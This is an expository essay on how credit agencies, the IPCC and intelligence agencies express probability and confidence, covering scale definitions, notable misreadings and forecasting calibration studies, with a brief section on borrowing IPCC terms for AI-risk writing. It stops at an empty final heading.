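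The defence also conflicts with Moody's stated intention in 2007 to give each grade the same expected loss across different kinds of debt. Nor does it account for how investors and regulators read the top grade. As Pollanen argues, they take AAA to mean that default is close to impossible, which is a claim about an amount of risk.

S&P's president, Deven Sharma, offered a different defence to Congress in October 2008, arguing that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. He was defending the quality of a forecast, which would make little sense if the ratings had forecast nothing.

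### Scale, incentives and correlation

A clearer rating scale would not have prevented the crisis by itself, because the agencies' assumptions about correlation, the tendency of loans to default together, would still have been wrong. Suppose a pool holds 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and its senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them default. The chance of that is about 1 in 50 million if the defaults are independent, but 1 in 20 if the bonds all default together or not at all. The tranche's estimated safety therefore depends almost entirely on the correlation assumption, and a few good years provide little evidence about whether that assumption is right.

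A model can also be wrong when the rating scale is clear. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) examines a product that bet on the creditworthiness of companies and increased its bets after losses. Moody's rated one of these products Aaa in March 2007, which implied a modelled chance of default within a year of less than 1 in 250,000. It defaulted that November. Gordy and Willemann also ran S&P's model for similar products for ten million simulated years, starting from market conditions in March 2007. The simulated cost of insuring a basket of corporate debt never rose above 1.02% a year, but the actual cost reached 1.445% within eleven months. Costs in late 2007 were comparable to those in 2002, so the model had ruled out levels that had occurred five years earlier.

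The conflict of interest was a separate problem, though it affected the other two. The banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies. The softer Aaa target began with a memo about competition. Moody's gave its managing directors targets for both market share and ratings quality, and in October 2007 one director wrote that a firm that stopped winning business and lost market share would "cease to be relevant".

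The evidence on correlation assumptions is more ambiguous. After Moody's changed its assumptions in 2004 and 2005, someone at the company wrote in an internal email that the change had "made us more competitive". But when Moody's tested the new approach on four CDOs, expected losses were lower for two, about the same for one and higher for the fourth, so the change does not look designed only to produce better ratings.

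The confusion over the scale probably did most of its damage by helping these errors spread. Every product was graded with the same set of letters, so a bank or pension fund could replace a corporate bond with a CDO tranche of the same grade and stay within its rules. The rules did not require anyone to check whether the two grades rested on similar evidence.

### What the agencies publish now

Moody's now adds "(sf)" to its structured-finance grades to remove any presumption that they will behave like corporate grades with the same letter, though it still hopes the two will perform about equally well over long periods. The 1989 table remains in use. In 2023 Moody's had no plans to revise it, but warned that it is "highly stylized" and not meant to match past or future results. The definitions still linked to the table in September 2026, according to *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk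 consistency* (2025), which uses it to set thresholds for grading CLOs.

The agencies also publish the default record of their grades. S&P Global's *2019 Annual Global Structured Finance Default and Rating Transition Study* (2020) reports that 1.9% of its structured-finance ratings defaulted in 2019, compared with an average of 3.7% a year. Readers can use such studies to see how often a grade has defaulted and how that rate has varied. Moody's cautions that default rates for corresponding grades often differ significantly between agencies, so readers need the study from the agency that issued the rating. A newly invented product has no default record, and the one Gordy and Willemann studied had none when S&P gave the first example an AAA in 2006.

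## The climate panel's likelihood and confidence scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a likelihood scale to state how probable an outcome is and a confidence scale to rate how good the evidence for a finding is. With two scales, it tries to avoid a problem with credit ratings, where an Aaa on a newly invented security looked the same as an Aaa on a type of bond with decades of records behind it.

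The panel dates from 1988, has 195 member governments and works in cycles of about seven years. Its authors review published research instead of doing their own. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. Many of their findings concern the end of the century, so people will make decisions based on these findings long before the outcomes are known.

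### What the two scales mean

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines the likelihood terms as follows. The three terms marked with an asterisk are optional.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50%, up to 100% |
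| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of the terms set only a lower or upper bound on the probability. "Likely" means at least about 66%, and "unlikely" means at most about 33%. The ranges therefore overlap, and an outcome with a 97% probability is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". The note describes the boundaries as "fuzzy", so a 65% chance could also be called "likely".

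The terms stand for ranges of probability, so readers can do rough calculations with them. If an event that would cost $100 million is "likely", the expected loss is between $66 million and $100 million. If each of three events in a sequence is "likely" given the earlier ones, the probability of all three is between 29% and 100%, so the whole sequence can be unlikely even though each step is likely. The terms at the bottom of the table are the least informative because their ranges extend down to zero. "Exceptionally unlikely", for example, covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion.

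Authors base confidence on two judgements. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both ratings, and authors express it in five levels, from "very low" to "very high".

The note has no formula for converting a position on the grid into a confidence level, and it allows authors to assign different levels to the same position. Confidence is therefore an ordinal rating, and the note states that it "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

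### When authors may give a likelihood

What authors may report depends on how much they know about the quantity in question.

| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, poorly understood or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
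| A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, if confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, if confidence is high or very high |

Authors who meet the condition in the last two rows don't have to state their confidence, so a reader who sees "very likely" with no confidence level beside it should assume that confidence is at least high. The note also forbids authors to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, because giving an event a 33–66% chance implies knowing that it is neither rare nor nearly certain.

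In 2007, for example, Working Group III estimated that cutting emissions enough to stabilise greenhouse gases at between 445 and 710 parts per million would leave global GDP in 2030 between 3% lower and slightly higher than it would otherwise be. It labelled this finding "high agreement, medium evidence".

Under the 2010 rules, the authors would begin with those two ratings. Agreement is high but evidence is not robust, so they should assign confidence or quantify the uncertainty "when possible". They would then consider what they know about the quantity. Because they have a range for a named year, the finding belongs in the fourth row, and they should give the range a likelihood if they can.

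The authors can't assign a likelihood to the range, because it was the spread of best estimates from several economic models with different assumptions about technical progress and how people respond to energy prices. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's work in *Climate Change Assessments* (2010) and warned that such a spread is not a prediction interval, meaning a range with a known chance of containing the true value. If all the models made the same mistake about technology, for example, the true cost could lie outside the whole range. The authors would have to use a confidence level instead, probably medium or high. If they couldn't justify one, they would keep the label they printed in 2007.

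Working Group I could assign a likelihood to its 2007 finding that ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica had "very likely contributed to sea level rise over 1993 to 2003" because the claim was either true or false, covered a specific period, and concerned something scientists had measured.

### High confidence in statements that could not fail

The IPCC adopted these rules after a decade of problems with earlier ones. In its first two assessments, each chapter team described uncertainty in its own way. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000 for the Third Assessment Report. It required authors to explain their basis for assigning a probability. A workshop in 2004 led to a short revised note, IPCC (2005), for the Fourth Assessment Report.

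That note offered several scales. Working Group I mostly used likelihood, Working Group II mostly used confidence, and Working Group III used only evidence and agreement. A government official comparing a finding about sea level with one about crop yields was therefore often comparing a likelihood with a confidence rating.

The confidence scale also had numbers at that time:

| Confidence in the 2007 report | Chance of being correct |
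|---|---|
| Very high | At least 9 out of 10 |
| High | About 8 out of 10 |
| Medium | About 5 out of 10 |
| Low | About 2 out of 10 |
| Very low | Less than 1 out of 10 |

This made every confidence rating a probability on paper, even when the finding was too vague to have one. Working Group II, for instance, had "very high confidence" that nearly all European regions would suffer from "some future impacts" of climate change, which would be true if each region had one unusually bad harvest. It also had "high confidence" in a passage predicting that summer rainfall in Central and Eastern Europe would decrease, health risks from heatwaves would increase and forests would grow less, but the passage gave no date or assumed amount of warming.

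The InterAcademy Council objected that such statements were too vague to refute. It granted that the Central European passage might well have an 80% chance of being true "under some set of circumstances", but that probability is of little use to readers. If the practice continued, the council expected authors to write ever vaguer conclusions, until "very high confidence" meant very little. Nobody could check the calibration of such ratings either, because counting the correct findings requires knowing what each one predicts, where and by when.

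Giving a date doesn't always make a prediction possible to score. Working Group II also gave high confidence to the statement that in some African countries, yields from rain-fed farming "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". The prediction still can't be scored now that 2020 has passed, because "up to 50%" is compatible with a fall of 50%, 5% or nothing. The council noted that the phrase arguably made the conclusion certain to be true. Many readers would have taken it as a warning that yields might halve, but the evidence for that was a small number of unpublished studies. The rating was therefore probably far too high for the warning that people remembered, even though it was too low for the literal claim.

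The best-known error in the 2007 report also involved the wording of probabilities. Working Group II wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at its current rate, which mixes a term from the confidence scale with the word "likelihood". In the next sentence, it wrote that their area would "likely shrink" from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Glaciers that have disappeared can't also cover 100,000 square kilometres, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. But if "very high" meant at least 90% and "likely" meant more than 66%, they add up to more than 156%. A simple check for coherence would have shown that something was wrong, without any knowledge of glaciers. David Saltz, an expert reviewer, noticed the contradiction in a draft and commented, "100,000? You just said it will disappear",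 but it remained in the published report.

The council recommended that authors give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and that they record how they reached each rating, since readers couldn't tell whose judgement the ratings reflected. The 2010 guidance note adopted much of this. It removed the numbers from the confidence scale and required a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each key finding. It also warned that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them.

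Without the numbers, the confidence scale no longer looked like a probability scale, but removing them didn't make the findings more precise. The note advises authors to avoid findings so general that they "lose substantive meaning", but an author who ignored that advice could still give the sentence about European regions very high confidence. The terms also stayed the same, so "high confidence" means about 8 in 10 in the 2007 report but has no numerical value in later ones.

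### How readers take the words

The likelihood scale has a different weakness, which is that readers don't necessarily use its definitions. According to research reviewed by the InterAcademy Council, people who see only the words tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people interpreted the terms very differently even when they had the IPCC's table of definitions. Readers were more likely to understand the intended meaning when the sentence gave the range as well as the word. A multi-country study by Budescu and colleagues in 2014 also found that readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended, and that printing the numbers helped.

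Reading likelihood terms as closer to 50% than intended causes larger proportional errors at the low end of the scale. Suppose an event would cost $100 million, and a reader takes every term to be 20 percentage points closer to 50% than intended. A 95% chance becomes 75%, so the expected loss falls from $95 million to $75 million, which is about a fifth too low. A 5% chance becomes 25%, so the expected loss rises from $5 million to $25 million, which is five times the intended figure. The rare and severe harms that dominate many risk assessments are at this low end.

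Mastrandrea and colleagues caution that readers may also interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are. If a reader takes "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when the outcome is a disaster, and then multiplies that probability by the size of the disaster, the reader has counted severity twice.

The guidance note only partly deals with these problems. When authors have enough information, it recommends giving a range such as 90–95%, or a full distribution, instead of the words. But it doesn't require authors who write "very likely" to print "90–100%" beside it, so their readers have to rely on the table of definitions, which was not enough in the 2009 experiment. Adding the range would take a few characters, and it's hard to see a good reason to omit it.

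### Whether confidence and likelihood differ

The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn have objected that the two scales are poorly defined and overlap. For example, when a likelihood comes from expert judgement, disagreement among the experts affects both scales. It lowers the rating for agreement, and therefore the confidence, and it widens the range of probabilities the experts would jointly accept.

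The InterAcademy Council made a related complaint, using the example of a throw of two fair dice. One could have very high confidence that the throw is extremely unlikely to produce two sixes, but it would be simpler to say that two sixes are extremely unlikely. The chance is 1 in 36, or 2.8%, and stating a confidence level adds no information.

Dice are an unusually favourable case for this argument, though, because everyone knows how they work. Suppose a flood has occurred in 7 of 10 recorded years in one valley and in 700 of 1,000 in another. An analyst who relied only on these frequencies would put the probability of a flood next year at 70% in both. After one more year without a flood, the first estimate would fall to 64%, while the second would still be 69.9%. Someone who has to buy insurance today should use 70% in either valley. Someone who can wait and study the river first has much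 more reason to do so in the first valley, which a reader can't tell from the probability alone.

There is a good case for reporting the strength of the evidence separately, but the IPCC's own version is hard to apply. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) notes that the panel pays close attention to its wording but that this may not always make things much clearer. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), one aim of the new guidance was to distinguish the different metrics more clearly. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both*, a later study of three IPCC special reports, mentions criticism that the framework was applied inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. It also found that the use of confidence terms, which had increased significantly in earlier reports, continued to increase. This matters for calculating expected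 losses because a confidence term doesn't supply a probability.

Another drawback of requiring high confidence for a likelihood is that it rules out probabilities where the evidence is thin, including for some of the worst possible outcomes. If climate scientists decline to estimate the chance of an extreme rise in sea level, the engineers designing a coastal city's sea wall will have to assume one, and they probably know less about it. On the other hand, the 2007 warning about African farming shows how a weakly supported figure can spread once it has the panel's authority behind it. The guidance note encourages authors to describe low-probability, high-impact outcomes with numbers when possible and in words when not. For a decision that can't wait, stating a wide range and explaining its basis seems better than leaving each reader to guess, although the existing rule is safer for findings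 that people will quote without the explanation.

### Toward the Seventh Assessment Report

The 2010 note remained the panel's reference point well into its current cycle, which began in 2023. *Background material* (IPCC, 2026), written by the steering committee for two workshops in Reading that February, still cites the note as the basis for confidence statements. The panel has not endorsed the paper. The panel was already working on its next report, and scheduled expert review of the first draft of the physical-science volume for 10 August to 2 October (IPCC, 2026).

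Several proposals would change how authors arrive at their ratings. Participants in a 2023 workshop reported by the University of East Anglia suggested rewriting the uncertainty rules so that they work across disciplines. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026), complain that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a process that others could repeat. They want authors who assess the effects of past climate policies to base their ratings on systematic reviews, which search for, select and appraise studies by a stated procedure. Mastrandrea, who led the drafting of the 2010 note, co-wrote the paper.

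The IPCC background paper points to a similar method from medicine called GRADE, which rates the certainty of a body of evidence by checking for bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and selective publication. Such a procedure could make it easier to see why one team wrote "medium confidence" and another "high", though the result would still be an ordinal rating.

### Borrowing the terms for AI risk

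In *AIS terminology proposal*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, Egg Syntax (2024) suggested that AI safety writers adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially in work for the public. Egg Syntax argued that climate scientists had used defined terms for decades in a field with a similar mix of real disagreement, honest confusion and bad faith, and that writers on AI risk already used words such as "likely", so they might as well use them consistently. Intelligence agencies have their own lists of probability terms, but Egg Syntax thought the IPCC's was a reasonable default.

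The best argument against the idea, according to Egg Syntax, is that AI safety writers sometimes need more extreme probabilities than the scale provides. The scale's highest term starts at 99%, and its lowest covers everything from 0 to 1%. A reviewer could correctly describe both a 1-in-200 risk and a 1-in-a-million risk as "exceptionally unlikely", although the expected loss from the first is 5,000 times as large if the harm is the same. Egg Syntax answered that writers should probably give actual numbers in such extreme cases.

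One reader suggested putting the number or range in brackets after each likelihood term, so that nobody has to look it up in a table. This format also worked better in the experiments on climate reports. In the comments on *AIS terminology proposal*, Egg Syntax agreed that it is often an improvement, but added that giving only the numbers is usually best.

The proposal covers the IPCC's vocabulary but not the conditions for using it, which would be harder to meet. To assess the claim that people will lose control of an AI system within ten years, with catastrophic results, a writer would first have to define "lose control" and "catastrophic" precisely enough to tell whether the event had happened. Because experts disagree about how likely the event is and there is no record of similar events, an author team following the 2010 note would probably have to write "limited evidence, low agreement"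 and give no likelihood. A writer who borrowed only the vocabulary could call the same event "unlikely (0–33%)", and readers who know the term from climate reports might assume high confidence in that rating.

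## Probability words in intelligence estimates

Readers of intelligence reports usually can't check the evidence behind a term like "very likely", because the sources are secret. They therefore depend more on the wording than readers of climate science, who can look up the published studies. In 1951 US intelligence officials discovered that they hadn't agreed on what their probability words meant.

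In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies, concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that oversaw the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalled answering that the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer surprised the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

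Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they approved the wording. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. About twenty experts and a committee of senior intelligence officials had worked on the text without noticing the disagreement. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had spent five months approving wording without agreeing on the odds it expressed.

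The agencies used the phrase again that May in a follow-up, *NIE 29/1* (1951), and wrote that recent developments gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. A reader who had started with an estimate of 20% and one who had started with 80% could both accept that statement, but neither would know how much to change their estimate.

### Kent's table and the poets

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They started again from the numbers and settled on five categories:

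| Term | Probability | Implied range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modifiers, including the "serious" in "serious possibility". This was rather like the climate panel's practice of giving no likelihood where the evidence is too thin. Other intelligence offices defined their terms differently. Photo interpreters called a building's function "possible" when it was more likely than any other function they had considered, which was closer to "probable" on Kent's scale. One research project labelled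 military units "firm" to mean they were 90–95% likely to exist.

Some people pasted the table on their office walls, but others laughed at it. Kent called the opponents who had thought hardest about it "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. The poets also valued phrases such as "may well", which let a writer hint at odds when the evidence wouldn't support stating any. Kent thought this was fudging, and the poets invited him to try writing something without it.

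The poets' best argument was that many readers are poets too, so a writer who tries hard to be exact may still fail to convey the exact meaning to them. Kent conceded this and said he deplored it. He had seen a version of the problem himself. If analysts call a 30% chance of something important "improbable", readers may dismiss it, although a 30% chance of a war deserves a lot of attention.

Kent's strongest argument seems to me to be the one about writers. The board members had been trying to quote odds, but because they never stated them, they couldn't discover that they disagreed. A writer can deal with careless readers by putting the number beside the word, but even a careful reader can't recover a judgement that the writers never reached. Kent only wanted analysts to choose a word from the table, not to put a number beside it. He gave up on printing the table in every estimate after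 meeting inertia and opposition and losing his only firm ally, Foster, who left early on. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that the CIA's journal published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the chiefs privately put the plan's probability of success at about 30%, but wrote that it had "a fair chance of success", a phrase that wasn't in Kent's table. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. On Kent's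 table, 30% is "probably not", which would have been hard to mistake for encouragement, though nobody can know whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion.

### The American and British scales today

US analysts now work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies. Later technical amendments did not change the directive's probability terms. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", whose current version appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

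| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
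| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

The two US terms in each row are alternatives, and the directive discourages analysts from mixing the two sets in one report. The UK ranges have gaps between them, so there is no term for a 22% chance or for exactly 50%. The British used academic research to choose terms and ranges close to what an average reader would assume. Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability* explains the terms to the public, who have seen phrases like "realistic possibility" in the organisation's updates on the war in Ukraine.

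People who read reports from more than one of these systems can easily misread the probability terms. A US intelligence analyst who calls an event "very unlikely" means it has a 5–20% chance, while a climate scientist means 0–10%. If the event would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $5–20 million on the analyst's scale and at most $10 million on the climate scientist's. The climate scientist would call a 15% chance only "unlikely", and the analyst would call a 2% chance "almost no chance". The US and British intelligence scales also differ, with a 40% chance being "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

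The scale also has to be used by analysts if it is to help. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The analyst considers seven categories too fine for forecasting human behaviour and proposes four. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that readers shouldn't assume every "likely" in an American report means 55–80%.

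### When likelihood and confidence share a sentence

Both governments also ask analysts to report their confidence separately from likelihood, as the climate panel does. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

As with climate findings, how to act on a probability depends partly on the strength of the evidence behind it. A minister who is told there is a 70% chance that a government is building a secret weapons plant has much more reason to wait for further intelligence if the estimate rests on one untested informant than if ten independent sources support it.

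Directive 203 prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may combine the two. An analyst who writes "We have moderate confidence that an attack is very likely" means that the chance of an attack is 80–95% and that the evidence for this is moderately good. A reader may take "moderate" as a reason to lower the probability. Kent had noticed a similar problem with "we believe it likely", since his office used both "we believe" and "likely" to mean about 75%. A reader who took both literally would multiply 0.75 by 0.75 and get about 56%, rather than the intended 75%.

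A research paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, describes senior officials who were puzzled by assessments that expressed both likelihood and confidence in one sentence. It also concludes that repeated revisions of the guidance never produced an unambiguous definition of the confidence levels. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) observes that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define "confidence".

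Separating probability from confidence does not help if analysts report only one of them. In January 2017 the US agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election. Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out that it contained a guide to the probability terms, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The NSA may have thought the claim less probable, or it may have thought the claim equally probable but the evidence weaker. The published judgement fits both readings, and a confidence rating has no numerical range that could show which is right.

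### Can analysts support the numbers?

For decades, people debated whether intelligence estimates should express probability in words or numbers, but they had little data. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, complain that the profession's standards came from prominent insiders whose ideas nobody tested systematically. The best test of working analysts was done in Canada.

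*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts attached probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, using a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, and removed the numbers from the finished reports. Two outside experts then worked out what had happened, which left 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes.

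In 94% of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

A forecaster who always gave the overall rate at which the predicted events happened would score 0.240. The analysts' skill at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't, called discrimination, lowered their score from that baseline by 0.182, and imperfect calibration raised it by 0.016.

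The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they gave a 75% chance, for example, tended to happen more than 75% of the time. Mandel and Barnes found that raising the odds to the power of 2.2, which turns 3 to 1 (75%) into about 11 to 1 (92%), corrected most of the error. After the adjusted forecasts were rounded to the unit's own scale, their average gap from observed frequencies was 4.6 percentage points, down from 12.7. However, Mandel and Barnes chose the power to fit the same forecasts, so it would probably do less well on new ones. The adjustment also changes every 90% into 100%, which is dangerous because a minister could take a likely event to be certain.

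Vague writing limited which forecasts the study could check. Of 2,315 forecasts that didn't depend on some other event, about 16% used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too imprecise to express as numbers. Of the rest, about 20% had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the forecast was not specific enough. Counting the excluded forecasts in various ways worsened the Brier score only to 0.090 or 0.097, so the good result doesn't depend on leaving them out. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for the idea that the analysts succeeded because they picked easy topics. It converted the verbal terms in 2,013 forecasts to numbers and again found very good calibration, with some underconfidence.

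*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a much larger study, reached almost the opposite conclusion. In it, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries made 63,130 judgements. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Being less certain about everything would have improved the scores of 96% of participants.

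The studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but working conditions probably explain much of the difference in calibration. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager, while the officials gave quick survey answers about many subjects. This suggests that good calibration depends partly on how forecasts are made, and that the same analyst may deserve much less trust when answering without that process.

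### What rounding to words costs

Even well-calibrated analysts might gain nothing from distinguishing 62% from 67%. The Canadian study can't show whether they do, because its analysts had only nine numbers to choose from. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions about world politics. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015.

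They scored the original percentages, then rounded each one to the midpoint of a verbal category and scored it again. With three equal categories for low, moderate and high confidence, a forecast of 97% becomes 83.3%. If the event happens, the squared error rises from 0.0009 to 0.028. The two-category version represents phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that the analysts think something is more likely than not. "Superforecasters" were the top 2% of each year's forecasters.

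| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Loss with Directive 203's seven terms | Loss with three categories | Loss with two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The losses are average percentage increases in the Brier score. Superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original errors were small and partly because a few questions raise the average. Their median loss was 55% with three categories and 142% with two.

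Official vocabularies consistently reduce accuracy, as Friedman and colleagues conclude, but for most forecasters the seven terms of Directive 203 reduced it very little. The larger losses came from coarser practices, such as reporting only a confidence level, as the 2017 assessment did. The test did not include the four categories proposed in The Cipher Brief, but they would probably lose less accuracy than three categories and more than seven.

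The results also undercut Kent's division of analysts into poets and mathematicians. Among forecasters of similar general skill, those with more education or better numeracy did not gain noticeably more from using precise numbers. Practice, teamwork and an hour of training made more difference.

The calculation makes the verbal categories look better than they are because it assumes that readers know the published range and take its midpoint. Real readers often supply their own meaning. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* examines a study in which analysts read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. Their estimates correlated strongly with their personal forecasts on the same questions. Perhaps the reports had persuaded them, but they may also have read their own opinions into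 the words. Dhami (2018) adds that agencies build on one another's reports, so one misreading can compound into others. For example, if a colleague writes "likely" to mean 80% and an analyst reads it as 60%, then combines it with an independent condition that has a 60% chance, the analyst will get 36% for both together instead of 48%.

### The objection that numbers convey false precision

Many intelligence professionals accept that words are vague and prefer them for that reason. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, except in conviction, when both come from gut feeling. The US National Intelligence Council wrote in 2007 that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The British government similarly justifies its probability yardstick by saying that most intelligence judgements don't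 rest on quantitative data.

The rounding study partly answers Lowenthal's question. If the difference between 60% and 70% were only a matter of conviction, rounding away such differences would not make forecasts less accurate, but it did for good forecasters. The British reason for avoiding numbers also applies to the yardstick's words. "Unlikely" means about 25–35%, a range only ten points wide, so an analyst whose evidence can't support a number in that range can't justify using the word either.

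In survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online, respondents who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser 2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*). This runs against the more serious worry about numbers, that a president who sees "70%" may think somebody calculated it, and so gather less information or take a risk that "likely" would not have justified. The decisions in the experiments were hypothetical, so the result may not carry over to a real crisis.

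The same experiments also found that when respondents estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. The 2025 survey of officials did not find this effect. A random subset of its judgements used the American verbal terms instead of numbers and showed much the same bias. The survey also found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. An agency that starts asking for numbers should therefore probably train its analysts and track their accuracy, which is much easier with numbers.

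Numbers also make disagreement visible. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was there at 60%, while other analysts settled on 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it a "55-45 situation", and in other accounts he treated it as a coin flip. He ordered the raid anyway, apparently aware that the figures were inexact. In 1951 the board members had disagreed by far more, but the policymakers who relied on them didn't know this until one policymaker happened to ask.

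A number can still mislead readers who see it without its caveats. Kent's office once had to produce tables of how a foreign power might divide a stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The staff overprinted the tables in red with a warning not to use them without the accompanying cautions, in case somebody tore them out of the report. An analyst today can keep the caveats close to the number by writing "about 30%, and probably between 15% and 50%" and explaining the basis for the range in the next sentence. This conveys the weakness of the evidence better than "30%" or "unlikely" alone.

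### Short questions and long ones

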